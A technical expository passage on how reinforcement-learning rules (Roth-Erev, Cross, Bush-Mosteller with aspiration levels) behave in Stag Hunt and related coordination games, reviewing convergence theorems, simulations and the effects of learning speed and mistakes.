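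*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) derives a more general test that recovers the same kind of boundary in any two-action coordination game. The test allows one agent's lead to make up for the other's shortfall. In Stag and Hare, for example, suppose the agents start with probabilities 0.7 and 0.85 of playing Stag. The second agent at first plays Stag less, because its partner is below the threshold of 0.75. But the first agent rises past the threshold before the second falls below it, and both end up playing Stag. With more actions, the test is still valid but misses most of the starting points that lead to the equilibrium. In random games with six actions per player, about 57 percent of starting points led to the chosen equilibrium, but the basic version of the test could identify only 0.1 percent in advance.

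These boundaries assume that both agents learn at the same speed. That holds for two agents using Cross's rule with the same learning rate, but Roth-Erev agents take steps of about 1/Q, so the one that has earned more learns more slowly. If one agent plays Stag 90 percent of the time and its partner 10 percent, the frequent Stag player earns about 0.17 a round and its partner about 0.77. The frequent Stag player's total therefore grows much more slowly, which makes its later steps larger. It will tend to stop playing Stag before its partner learns to play it, so mismatched pairs do somewhat worse than the curve suggests.

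### How chance carries a pair to Stag

A pair at even odds is well inside Hare's basin, so its average path always ends at joint Hare.

Individual pairs can leave the average path, most easily in the first few rounds. With starting propensities of 1, a single joint Stag raises each agent's probability of playing Stag from 0.5 to 0.667, while the expected change is a fall of only 0.027, so chance has a much larger effect than the average tendency at this stage. Later, both the random steps and the expected changes shrink, but the random steps partly cancel out while the expected changes keep adding up.

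Starting propensities of 10 make an early escape much harder. To pass the threshold in an unbroken run, the pair would need 21 joint Stags in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 84 million. The pair could also cross more gradually, but it would need a long period of luck to overcome the average pull toward Hare. As in the Pólya urn, the size of random departures from the average path is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the starting total. A pair with very large, equal starting propensities will almost certainly settle on Hare.

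The same logic applies to agents who have already played for a long time, since their totals are large too. Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, studies Roth-Erev agents with positive payoffs who are already close to a strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any player who switched alone would lose. Joint Stag and joint Hare are both strict. She proves an upper bound on the chance that the agents ever stray more than a given distance from the replicator path, and this bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds already played. The bound shows only that the probability of reaching the equilibrium gets closer to one the later the agents are found near it, although Ianni's summary describes them as reaching it with probability one. A pair that has just reached 0.8 after three lucky rounds could still end up playing Hare.

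Lock-in is also much slower on Stag than on Hare. Near joint Stag, the advantage of Stag over Hare is 0.25 and each agent's total grows by about 1 a round, so the remaining chance of Hare falls roughly as the number of rounds to the power −1/4. Near joint Hare, the advantage is 0.75 and the total grows by 0.75 a round, so the remaining chance of Stag falls roughly as one over the number of rounds. If two agents each have a 4 percent chance of playing Hare after 1,000 rounds, that chance will fall to 2 percent by about round 16,000. If they instead each have a 4 percent chance of playing Stag after 1,000 rounds, it will fall to 2 percent by about round 2,000.

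### What Hopkins and Posch proved

The average path alone cannot show where random learners finish, because they might get stuck at an unstable point or never settle. Hopkins and Posch rule out both possibilities for a large class of games. They assume that all agents use the basic Roth-Erev rule without discounting, start with a positive propensity for every action, and always receive payoffs between a positive minimum and some maximum.

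The main theorem shows that learning has probability zero of ending at two kinds of point. The first is any point that is not a Nash equilibrium, such as one agent always playing Stag and the other always playing Hare. The second is any linearly unstable equilibrium, meaning one from which some small deviations grow exponentially at first. In a two-player game, the standard replicator dynamics are enough to check for linear instability, even though the agents may learn at different speeds. The mixed equilibrium in Stag and Hare is linearly unstable because a small shift by both agents toward the same action grows.

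The argument that learning does not converge to points that are not equilibria depends on agents never completely abandoning an action. At such a point, some agent has a better action that it has almost stopped using. The propensity for that action never falls, and the agent's total propensity grows by at most a fixed amount each round, so the chance of trying the action in round n is at least some constant divided by n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent will try it infinitely often. Each try earns a high payoff and raises the action's propensity, and the expected motion increases its probability. Hopkins and Posch show that the probability therefore cannot go to zero.

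A second result shows that agents using Roth-Erev learning settle on a pure equilibrium with probability one in rescaled partnership games, apart from special cases with ties. In a partnership game, both players always get the same payoff. A rescaled partnership game can be turned into a partnership game by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding amounts that depend only on the other player's action. These changes do not affect which action is better for either player.

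Stag and Hare belongs to this class. Subtracting 0.75 from an agent's payoff whenever its partner plays Stag gives each agent 0.25 for a joint Stag, 0.75 for a joint Hare, and 0 for a mismatch. The same can be done for any two-action coordination game, including asymmetric ones such as the battle of the sexes. Each player gains by matching, so the sum of their two matching payoffs minus the sum of their two mismatching payoffs is positive. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a suitable number makes this result equal for both players, and the permitted additions can then remove every remaining difference between their payoffs.

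The rescaled payoffs also explain why the pair cannot cycle forever. Each agent's expected payoff in the rescaled game is

V = 0.25xy + 0.75(1 − x)(1 − y).

Along the average path, V rises until the motion stops, so the path cannot return to an earlier point. V is 0.1875 at the mixed equilibrium, 0.25 at joint Stag and 0.75 at joint Hare, which means it can increase on the way to either match.

The proof does not cover Stag and Hare as written, because playing Stag alone gives a payoff of 0 and the theorem needs every payoff to be positive. An agent that plays Stag alone adds nothing to its total, so its steps may not shrink on the schedule the proof assumes. Adding 0.01 to every payoff solves this without changing the equilibria or the threshold. The theorem then applies, and with probability one, both agents end up playing Stag or both end up playing Hare.

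The original game very probably has the same outcomes. A mismatch is harder to sustain there because the player choosing Stag alone gets a payoff of zero, which doesn't reinforce Stag, and gets 0.75 whenever it tries Hare. But this argument covers only one game and does not replace the missing step in the general proof.

The theorem also doesn't give the probability of each outcome. As Ianni notes, earlier work implies that Roth-Erev learners have a positive chance of reaching any strict equilibrium, so both Stag and Hare are possible when payoffs are positive. How often each occurs depends on the starting propensities. When these are small, the sizes of the basins of attraction only roughly indicate how likely each outcome is.

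Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, proves that when every player uses the Roth-Erev rule, they stop playing actions that fall to repeated elimination of dominated strategies. This result doesn't determine which action players choose in a coordination game, because each action is the best reply to itself and so is never eliminated. Beggs also proves that in two-player constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, average payoffs converge to the value of the game, the payoff each player can guarantee by playing well.

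Other learning rules also favor strict equilibria. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) studies a broad family of rules, including ones that use only received payoffs. Under these rules, an equilibrium is stable and attracts nearby play with arbitrarily high probability exactly when it is strict. In Stag and Hare, only the two matches meet this condition, which again excludes the mixed equilibrium.

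### The gap in the earlier proofs

Several earlier papers had reached similar conclusions, but Hopkins and Posch found that the proofs in those papers relied on theorems that did not apply. One of these theorems, by Pemantle, shows that a random process will not converge to an unstable point if chance keeps pushing it in every direction. This condition fails at a point where each agent plays only one action, because the agents' choices no longer vary. Jean-François Laslier and colleagues had used the theorem for two-action games, and Arthur had used it for a single agent.

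Another proof, by Aldo Rustichini, relied on a theorem about global attractors, which are points that attract every path. Even the best action is not a global attractor of the replicator dynamics, because an action that starts with probability zero stays there. Hopkins and Posch use an example from Arthur's variant of the rule to show that it is not safe to ignore those starting points, even though the agents begin with positive propensities for every action.

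In Arthur's variant, the total propensity grows by a fixed amount C each round. In a game where one action always pays 2 and the other always pays 1, Arthur's agents on average follow the replicator dynamics, which lead to the better action from any starting point where both actions have positive probability. Yet if C is below 1, agents lock in to the worse action with positive probability. In a two-action game, this cannot happen if C is larger than every payoff. Hopkins and Posch concluded that the earlier results were essentially right but needed different proofs.

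### When agents stop trying the alternative

Whether an agent can get stuck on a bad action depends on how quickly it stops trying the other one. If it plays the same action n times in a row and earns a positive payoff u each time, the chance that it tries the other action falls at a different rate under each rule.

| Rule | Chance of the other action falls like | Can the agent abandon it for good? |
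|---|---|---|
| Roth-Erev | 1/n | No |
| Arthur's variant | 1/n to the power u/C | Only if u is greater than C |
| Cross | (1 − θu) to the power n | Yes |
| Roth-Erev with discounting | (discount factor) to the power n | Yes |

If the agent's chances of trying the other action add up to infinity over all future rounds, it is certain to try that action again, but if the sum is finite, it has a positive probability of never doing so. The Roth-Erev rule is right on the border, with steps that shrink just slowly enough for the agent to learn and just fast enough for it to keep trying both actions. In Hopkins and Posch's example, agents can lock in to the worse action because its payoff of 1 is greater than C.

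Cross's rule takes steps that do not shrink with experience, so an early run of rewards can end an agent's experimentation altogether. According to Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, Börgers and Sarin proved that when payoffs are between 0 and 1, each player following the rule eventually settles on a single action with probability one. They also proved that if all actions are possible at the start, every combination of actions has some chance of becoming permanent, including combinations that are not equilibria. According to Hopkins and Posch, Arthur had shown that a single agent can likewise lock in to any inferior action if the step size is constant.

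In Stag and Hare with its original payoffs, Cross agents cannot lock into a mismatch. The lone Stag player earns 0, so its chance of playing Stag never rises while its partner plays Hare, and it will eventually try Hare itself. Adding 0.25 to every payoff makes lock-in possible. With a learning rate of 0.5 and even starting odds, about one pair in 200 mismatches in the first round and repeats that mismatch forever. Either agent could earn more by switching, but neither does because each has been rewarded so regularly for its own action.

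Börgers and Sarin also proved that the replicator dynamics describe Cross's rule over a fixed stretch of time, as the rounds become very frequent and each step becomes very small. In that limit, the randomness averages out and a pair at even odds moves toward Hare. This is compatible with the results above, which apply when the step size stays fixed while the number of rounds goes to infinity. The pair can then lock in elsewhere by chance. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) notes that a small rate of random choices can prevent agents with constant steps from settling on combinations that are not equilibria.

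Discounting has a similar effect on the Pólya urn. Suppose that before adding each new ball, the agent multiplies the old weights by 0.9. The total weight then never exceeds 10, so each new ball makes up at least a tenth of it. Each time the agent draws red, the weight of blue falls by 10 percent. Skyrms and Pemantle prove that with any discount factor below one, the agent eventually draws one color forever. With a factor of 0.9 and one ball of each color at the start, about 16 percent of urns produce only the color of the first draw.

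Both colors still give the same reward. Discounting reduces the weight of old rewards, so a color the agent has not used recently has almost no accumulated reward left to make the agent choose it again. Without discounting, the agent would have ended with a random preference and kept using both colors.

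## How disappointment makes agents abandon an action

Under the Roth-Erev rule and Cross's rule, playing Stag and failing to coordinate leaves an agent's probabilities of choosing each action unchanged. An agent with an aspiration level instead compares each payoff with that target and becomes less likely to repeat an action that falls short of it.

This changes which matches can last. An agent may abandon an action with a reasonably good payoff because it expected a higher one, and a single mistake may end a long run of successful coordination.

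### The Bush-Mosteller rule

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, study a version of the Bush-Mosteller rule that the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache had earlier explored by simulation. The agent first turns its payoff into a stimulus:

stimulus = (payoff − aspiration level) / (largest possible gap between a payoff and the aspiration level).

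The stimulus is always between −1 and 1. A positive stimulus is a reward and a negative one is a punishment. Let p be the chance of the action the agent just took, s the stimulus and θ the learning rate. Then

after a reward: p becomes p + θs(1 − p)

after a punishment: p becomes p + θsp.

A reward raises p by a fraction of the distance between p and one, while a punishment lowers p by a fraction of p, because s is then negative. The probability of the other action changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the aspiration level is below every payoff, punishments never occur and the rule works like Cross's, with the stimulus in place of the payoff.

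The agent needs slightly more information than under the earlier rules, because it has to know the largest possible gap, but the unit of payment no longer matters. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't matter either, as long as the aspiration level rises by the same amount. If the aspiration level stays the same, the constant can turn punishments into rewards.

Izquierdo and colleagues apply the rule to a stag hunt in which the actions are to cooperate or to defect:

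| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating corresponds to Stag and defecting to Hare, except that a defector now earns more if its partner cooperates. Both agents have an aspiration level of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5. The largest gap between a payoff and the aspiration level is 3.5, for the payoff of 4. If an agent starts with a 50% chance of cooperating, that chance changes as follows.

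| What happens | Payoff | Stimulus | New chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 1 | 0.750 |
| The agent cooperates alone | 0 | −1/7 | 0.464 |
| The agent defects alone | 3 | 5/7 | 0.321 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1/7 | 0.464 |

Cooperating alone is the only disappointing outcome, and the disappointment is mild because the payoff of 0 is only slightly below the aspiration of 0.5. When both agents are equally likely to cooperate or defect, the four outcomes are equally likely. The corresponding changes in an agent's probability of cooperating are +7/28, −1/28, −5/28 and −1/28, which add up to zero, so the expected change is zero.

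The pair will not stay there, however. If x is the agent's chance of cooperating and y is its partner's, the same calculation for any starting point gives an average change in x of

(θx/7) × [2y(1 − x) − (1 − y)].

If both chances are 0.6, the bracket is positive and both agents drift toward cooperation. If both are 0.4, it is negative and they drift toward defection. But if one is 0.6 and the other 0.4, the higher one falls and the lower one rises. Even odds are therefore a saddle point, which attracts pairs from some directions and repels them in others, much like the mixed equilibrium in Stag and Hare.

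### Self-reinforcing and self-correcting equilibria

Pairs of agents that use this rule tend to end up in one of two kinds of state. One is a self-reinforcing equilibrium, in which each agent is certain to take one action and the resulting payoffs satisfy both, so neither has a reason to change. Near such an equilibrium, the satisfying outcome is very likely, and each occurrence makes it more likely.

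In a self-correcting equilibrium, rewards and punishments balance. An agent that cooperates more than usual is disappointed more and then cooperates less, and the reverse happens if it cooperates too little. Flache and Macy (2002) defined this equilibrium as a point where the expected change is zero and both reward and punishment remain possible. Even odds of cooperating in the stag hunt above meet that definition, although pairs tend to move away from them. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore also required that the expected motion bring nearby pairs back.

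Neither kind has to be a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium depends on what an agent could earn by switching actions, but an agent using this rule checks only whether what it earned was good enough.

### How the aspiration level decides what survives

Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, proves whether and where these agents settle in any two-player, two-action game, provided that no payoff exactly equals an aspiration level. If at least one outcome satisfies both agents, the pair converges to such an outcome with probability one. If several outcomes do, and both agents start with some chance of each action, the pair has a positive probability of converging to each of them. If no outcome satisfies both agents, the pair never settles. For the stag hunt above, this gives four cases.

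| Aspiration level | Outcomes that satisfy both agents | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four | Either match or either mismatch can lock in |
| Between 0 and 1 | Joint cooperation, joint defection | Either match can lock in |
| Between 1 and 4 | Joint cooperation | The pair reaches joint cooperation with probability one |
| Above 4 | None | Both agents keep switching |

With an aspiration level of 0.5 (second row), the pair may end up cooperating or defecting. With an aspiration level of 2 (third row), a payoff of 1 is disappointing, so two agents who both defect will each become less inclined to defect.

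A self-correcting equilibrium complicates the guarantee in the third row. With an aspiration level of 2, the largest gap between a payoff and the aspiration level is also 2, and the four stimuli become 1 for joint cooperation, −1 for cooperating alone, 0.5 for defecting alone and −0.5 for joint defection. If both agents start with a 0.5 chance of cooperating, these stimuli move an agent's chance to 0.75, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.625 respectively. The changes again average to zero, but pairs of probabilities near this starting point now move back towards it on average. The higher aspiration level has turned the saddle point into an equilibrium where the agents keep switching between cooperating and defecting.

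The expected change in the agents' chances of cooperating even leads away from joint cooperation, the outcome that the pair is certain to reach. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.99 and have a learning rate of 0.5. In the next round, both cooperate with probability 0.98, and each agent's chance of cooperating then rises by 0.005. In nearly all other cases, one agent defects, which lowers its own chance of cooperating by about 0.25 and its partner's by about 0.5. On average, each agent's chance falls by about 0.0025. This average is negative only because the rare defections cause large drops, and the probability that neither agent ever defects again is 96 percent.

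A pair that hovers around even odds can therefore escape through a lucky series of joint successes. Flache and Macy call this stochastic collusion and find that the Roth-Erev rule can also produce it. How long the pair waits depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.5, two agents at even odds have about a 1 in 12 chance of starting to cooperate and never stopping. With a rate of 1/16, each success moves them so little that the chance is about 1 in 140 million.

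Izquierdo and colleagues show the effect in simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, which they create by swapping the two highest payoffs so that joint cooperation yields 3 and defecting on a cooperator yields 4. The aspiration level is 2, so joint cooperation is again the only outcome that satisfies both agents. With a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all of the 1,000 simulated pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a rate of 1/16, the pairs were still clustered around a self-correcting equilibrium after more than two million rounds, with each agent cooperating about 37 percent of the time. The theorem applies to both groups, but the slow learners would need more rounds to reach the outcome it predicts than any experiment or working system would run.

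The agents' chance of cooperating never reaches one in a finite number of rounds. Macy and Flache reported that every pair locked in to cooperation in some of their experiments. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that a simulated agent whose chance is exactly one must have departed from the learning rule, perhaps because the computer rounded the number up.

Macy and Flache concluded that stochastic collusion works only within a narrow range of aspiration levels. If aspirations are too low, joint defection satisfies agents and tends to attract them more strongly than joint cooperation does. If aspirations are too high, even joint cooperation disappoints them. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* reports a similar divide in a simulation of a coordination problem in a larger population. Agents with aspiration levels up to halfway between the lowest and highest payoffs settled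 on fixed actions, while those with higher aspirations behaved more randomly.

The range is narrower still in Stag and Hare, where only an aspiration level between 0.75 and 1 makes Hare disappointing and joint Stag satisfying. An agent that aspires to less than 0.75 finds Hare satisfying every time, so either match can lock in. Suppose both agents aspire to 0.9. Izquierdo's theorem then guarantees that they will end up playing Stag together, but doing so brings only a small reward, with a stimulus of 1/9, while playing Stag alone brings the largest possible punishment. If they learn slowly, they will hover around a self-correcting equilibrium where each plays Stag about 35 percent of the time and earns about 0.61 a round, less than the 0.75 they could have earned by playing Hare. Even with a learning rate of 0.5, a pair that starts with even odds of playing Stag or Hare has less than a one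 in a billion chance of starting an unbroken run of joint Stag.

### One slip or two

Izquierdo and colleagues also study agents with "trembling hands", who occasionally take the action they didn't choose and then learn from its payoff. With these slips, no match can last forever, and the starting probabilities eventually stop mattering. An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays above zero as the rate of slips goes to zero.

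Their main simulation of this uses the prisoner's dilemma again, with an aspiration level and a learning rate of 0.5. Joint cooperation and joint defection both satisfy the agents. When each agent started with a 0.9 chance of cooperating and never slipped, about 70 percent of pairs ended in joint cooperation and the rest in joint defection. The rule implies that neither agent ever defects in 56 percent of pairs, so the other pairs that ended in joint cooperation must have recovered after a defection. When the agents could slip, the simulations suggested that joint defection was the only stochastically stable outcome.

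This explanation applies equally to the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because with an aspiration level of 0.5 the same outcomes satisfy or disappoint the agents in both games. It therefore doesn't depend on defecting being strictly dominant, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two agents in the stag hunt have been cooperating for a long time and one defects by mistake. It gets 3, well above its aspiration level, which reinforces defection and lowers its chance of cooperating from nearly 1 to 0.64. Its partner is disappointed to get 0 for cooperating, so its chance of cooperating falls to 0.93. They have a 38 percent chance of returning to joint cooperation without another defection, and they may also recover after a few more. But they may end up in joint defection even if neither makes another mistake.

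Now suppose the two agents have been defecting for a long time and one cooperates by mistake. It gets 0, which makes it less likely to cooperate again, while its partner gets 3 for defecting and becomes more likely to defect again. The pair can leave joint defection only if both agents cooperate by mistake in the same round. They then get 4 each, and each agent's chance of cooperating jumps from nearly 0 to about one half.

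If each agent slips once in 100 rounds, one slips alone in about one round in 50, and both slip in one round in 10,000. If each slips once in 1,000 rounds, one slips alone in about one round in 500, and both slip in one in a million. As slips get rarer, exits from joint defection become rarer relative to exits from joint cooperation, so the pair spends nearly all its time defecting.

The preference for joint defection in the stag hunt comes from the learning rule, in particular from an aspiration level so low that a defector is always satisfied. Risk dominance cannot explain it. By the threshold formula, cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates with a probability above 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Payoff dominance cannot explain it either, because joint cooperation is the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

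Raising the aspiration level to 2 reverses the selection. Joint cooperation is then the only outcome that satisfies both agents, and the pair spends more time there as slips get rarer. But even uncommon slips can greatly disrupt cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated the prisoner's dilemma at this aspiration level with agents who slipped once in 1,000 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.5, the pair repeatedly left joint cooperation and returned to it. With a rate of 0.25, it usually took many rounds to return.

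Izquierdo concludes more generally, from this and related work, that an outcome's stability depends on how a switch affects both the agent that switches and the other agent. An outcome is "protected" if a player who switches alone never hurts anyone else. Joint defection in the stag hunt is protected, because a partner who cooperates by mistake raises the other agent's payoff from 1 to 3. Joint cooperation is not, because a partner who defects by mistake lowers it from 4 to 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, because that definition considers only the effect on the agent that switches. Mistakes can also help agents find a better outcome, as they do in some other learning models, but here they disrupt joint cooperation, the better outcome, more easily than joint defection.

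### Aspirations that follow experience

If an aspiration level of 0.5 favors defection and one of 2 favors cooperation, we need to know where aspirations come from, and a fixed aspiration level doesn't explain this. Past payoffs probably matter, since people who have earned 4 a round for years are unlikely to be satisfied with 1.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, require aspirations to be consistent with experience. Each agent's aspiration level stays fixed while it learns, but they accept a long-run outcome only if its average payoff equals, or very nearly equals, the aspiration level that led to it. The outcome also has to survive rare disturbances, in which an agent forgets what it has learned and starts again with randomly chosen probabilities. Without this second condition, almost any outcome could last, even a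 terrible one, because two agents who expected exactly its payoffs and were already certain to choose the actions that produce it would have no reason to change.

In the stag hunt, aspirations of 4 and 1 both pass this test. If the agents aspire to 4, every outcome except joint cooperation disappoints them, so after a disturbance they keep trying different actions until they cooperate again. They then earn about 4 a round, which matches their aspiration. If they aspire to 1, defecting always earns them at least that much, so it never disappoints them. One disturbance can break joint cooperation, but it takes two to break joint defection, so the agents end up defecting and earn about 1 a round, which again matches their aspiration.

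Bendor and colleagues show that whether joint cooperation and joint defection can both last depends on what a defector earns when its partner cooperates. Both can last if the defector earns more than it would from joint defection, even if joint cooperation pays much more. Suppose joint cooperation paid 10 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stayed the same. Cooperating would then be the better choice against any partner who cooperated more than one time in eight, so joint cooperation would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. But joint defection could still last among agents who aspired to a payoff of 1.

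If a lone defector earns less than it would from joint defection, only joint cooperation can last. Suppose defecting on a cooperator paid 0.5 instead of 3, and the agents aspired to 1. If a disturbance made one of two defectors start cooperating, it would get 0 and its partner would get 0.5. Both would be disappointed, and the partner would try cooperating. The first agent might go back to defecting, but Bendor and colleagues assume some inertia, so it might instead leave its probabilities unchanged for a while. The two could then cooperate in the same round and discover the payoff of 4. A single disturbance is therefore enough to end either joint defection or joint cooperation. The pair would spend some time in each and earn more than 1 on average, which contradicts the assumption that 1 was a realistic aspiration.

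In this earlier model, aspirations match experience but stay fixed. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, let them change between long blocks of play, rising if the agent's average payoff in the last block was above its aspiration and falling if it was below. The pairs of actions that can then persist are either Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off, or protected Nash equilibria. In the stag hunt, joint cooperation is Pareto-efficient and joint defection is a protected Nash equilibrium, so agents can still settle on the worse match when aspirations change. Which one they reach depends on their initial aspirations.

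Other models are more favorable to cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues report that Karandikar and colleagues, among others, found joint cooperation to be a common long-run outcome in stag hunts and related games, and in some settings the only one. Those models also assume inertia, so their results do not carry over directly to the Bush-Mosteller rule, which lacks it. Macy and Flache, by contrast, found that adaptive aspirations in their simulations did not move into the range that makes cooperation possible. Agents got used to the outcomes they experienced, which made joint cooperation less rewarding and joint defection less disappointing.

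Chasparis (2018), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, designed a rule to make agents reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Each agent's aspiration level is a running average of its payoffs that gives more weight to recent ones. The agent adjusts its probabilities by Cross's rule and occasionally acts at random. A payoff at or above the aspiration level has its full effect on the probabilities. A lower payoff has less effect, which falls to a small fraction, such as one hundredth, when the disappointment is large. The Bush-Mosteller rule would make a disappointing action less likely after the agent takes it. Chasparis's rule never does this, but it increases the action's probability very little.

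He tested the rule in a stag hunt that pays 5 each if both play A and 4 each if both play B. In a mismatch, the agent playing A gets 1 and the one playing B gets 3. A is the better choice only if the other agent plays A with probability above 0.6, so B is risk-dominant. With ordinary reinforcement and a 1 percent rate of random actions, the simulated agents ended up playing B, but they ended up playing A when he added the aspiration level.

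The aspiration level makes it easier for agents to leave the match on B than the match on A. When agents who are used to earning 5 both happen to play B, the payoff of 4 disappoints them and reinforces B very little. Agents who are used to earning 4 are more than satisfied when both play A, so A receives the full reinforcement. Chasparis argues that as random actions become rarer and disappointing payoffs count for less and less, the agents spend all their time in the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but he only sketches the proof of this last step.

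This does not contradict the finding that joint defection can last among agents with realistic aspirations, because the two results are about different games. Chasparis's theorem requires that at every equilibrium, some player could make everyone worse off by switching alone. In his stag hunt, an agent who leaves joint B for A gets 1 instead of 4 and reduces its partner's payoff from 4 to 3. Bendor and colleagues find that only the better match can last in this case too. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent who leaves joint defection raises its partner's payoff, so the theorem does not apply.

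Stag and Hare is on the border between these cases, because Hare gives an agent 0.75 whether or not its partner plays Stag. Neither Chasparis's theorem nor the 1994 theorem on coordination games covers Stag and Hare. Counting slips suggests, though, that joint Hare should last among agents who aspire to 0.75, because when one of them tries Stag, its partner still gets 0.75 and has no reason to try Stag as well.

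## Learning speed, mistakes and exploration

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (*Games*, 2026) finds that slow learning and frequent mistakes can both help two agents reach joint Stag.

In this model, Hare always pays the same amount, and the authors vary how much more joint Stag pays. Each agent starts with an even chance of each action. If it plays action K in round N, then

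chance of K becomes chance of K + α × (1 − chance of K) × (total earned from K so far) / (N × payoff for joint Stag).

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The rule resembles Cross's, except that the size of each step depends on all the payoffs the action has produced so far, not just the latest one.

The rule has a simpler form. Let R be the payoff for joint Stag divided by the payoff for Hare. Let J be the share of rounds so far in which both agents played Stag, and h the share in which this agent played Hare. Then

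after playing Stag: the chance of Stag closes a fraction αJ of its distance from one

after playing Hare: the chance of Stag falls by a fraction αh/R.

Suppose the payoff for joint Stag is four times the payoff for Hare, and both agents have a learning rate of 1. If both play Stag in the first round, J is 1 and each agent's chance of playing Stag rises from 0.5 to 1, so neither ever plays Hare. If an agent plays Hare in the first round, its chance of playing Stag falls only to 0.375. If it plays Stag alone, the chance stays at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a first joint Stag raises the chance only to 0.55, and a first Hare lowers it to 0.4875.

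The authors ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, stopping each one when the probabilities settled or after 100,000 rounds. They concentrated on the case where Stag pays four times as much as Hare, the ratio in the human experiment they wanted to model. With a learning rate of 1 and no mistakes, about half of the runs ended on Stag, compared with about 90 percent at a learning rate of 0.1. Pairs with one slow learner also did better than pairs of fast learners.

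The authors then gave fast learners a fixed probability of playing the opposite of the action they had chosen. The agents' average chance of choosing Stag was highest when this probability was between 0.2 and 0.3 for both agents. Slow learners tolerated more mistakes and did well at rates from 0 to about 0.5.

### Why slow learners end up on Stag

According to the paper, fast learners discover the value of playing Stag together only if both try it at the start. This happens a quarter of the time, so Stag's payoff has to be four times Hare's for Stag to be worthwhile. Slow learners have more time to try both actions before they settle on one.

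The argument about the factor of four is wrong. An agent that has chosen Stag needs only its partner to choose it too, which happens with probability one half. With payoffs of 4 and 1, Stag is worth 2 on average in the first round and Hare is worth 1.

The learning rule gives the same answer. At a learning rate of 1, an agent's chance of playing Stag rises by 1/2 with probability 1/4, falls by 1/(2R) with probability 1/2, and otherwise stays the same, so the average change is zero when R is 2. The paper's version of this calculation treats an agent that plays Stag alone as if it had played Hare, but even then the break-even point is 3. Joint Stag in the first round also explains only half of the fast learners' successes, because it occurs in a quarter of runs, while half of all runs end on Stag.

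Risk dominance explains the effect of slow learning better. When Stag's payoff is four times Hare's, an agent should play Stag if its partner does so with probability above 0.25. Stag is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and the average learning path from even odds leads to it. Slow learners stay close to that path, while a few unlucky rounds can move fast learners away from it.

For example, suppose both agents play Hare in the first five rounds. With a learning rate of 1, each agent's chance of playing Stag falls to 0.12, so the chance that both play it in the next round is 1.4 percent. With a learning rate of 0.1, each agent's chance falls only to 0.44, and the chance of a joint Stag is still 19 percent. A first joint Stag also has less effect if it comes late. At a learning rate of 1, it closes the whole distance to one in round 1, but only a tenth of it in round 10.

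In Stag and Hare, R is only 4/3, and very slow learning would have the opposite effect. While two slow learners are still choosing between Stag and Hare with near-even odds, they play Stag together in about a quarter of rounds, and each plays Hare in about half. J is then 0.25, which is less than h/R at 0.375, so both agents drift toward Hare. Fast learners would still lock in to Stag whenever they both played it in the first round, which happens a quarter of the time. Under this rule, very slow learning leads to Stag only if Stag's payoff is more than twice Hare's, which is also the condition for Stag to be risk-dominant.

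### When mistakes help

The authors' explanation for mistakes is that they break deadlocks. A similar calculation supports this and shows why the best rate is so high. Let p be the chance that an agent intends to play Stag and μ (mu) the chance that it does the opposite of what it intends. It then plays Stag with probability

q = p(1 − μ) + (1 − p)μ.

Suppose both agents have the same p, have stayed near it for a long time, and credit each payoff to the action they actually played. J is then about q² and h is about 1 − q, so the average change in p is zero when

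q³(1 − p) = p(1 − q)²/R.

If R is 4 and mistakes are rare, this equation has one stable solution near Hare and another near Stag. The solution near Hare disappears when the mistake rate μ reaches about 0.19, just below the range that worked best in the simulations. At a rate of 0.25, the only solution has each agent intending Stag about 95 percent of the time. Higher rates weaken that preference. At a rate of 0.5, the agents play at random regardless of what they intend, and p settles at two thirds.

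In Stag and Hare, the same mistakes remove the other solution. With R at 4/3 and a mistake rate of 0.25, the only stable solution has each agent intending Stag about 5 percent of the time. In the simulations, mistakes favor Stag, as slow learning does, because Stag is risk-dominant there.

Mistakes improve what agents learn, but agents benefit fully only if the mistakes later stop. With a mistake rate of 0.25 and R at 4, two agents who nearly always intend to play Stag do so together in only about 53 percent of rounds. If Hare has a payoff of 1, each earns about 2.4 a round. Fast learners who make no mistakes average 2.5, because they earn 4 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. Slow learners who make no mistakes average about 3.7.

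### Why mistakes hurt in the Bush-Mosteller simulations

Mistakes undermined cooperation in the trembling-hand simulations with the Bush-Mosteller rule, but they were much rarer than in the *Games* model, and the results concerned the very long run. Agents in the *Games* model make mistakes in a quarter of rounds, which is enough to change where the average motion leads. Even if two such agents both intend Hare, they play Stag together about once every 16 rounds.

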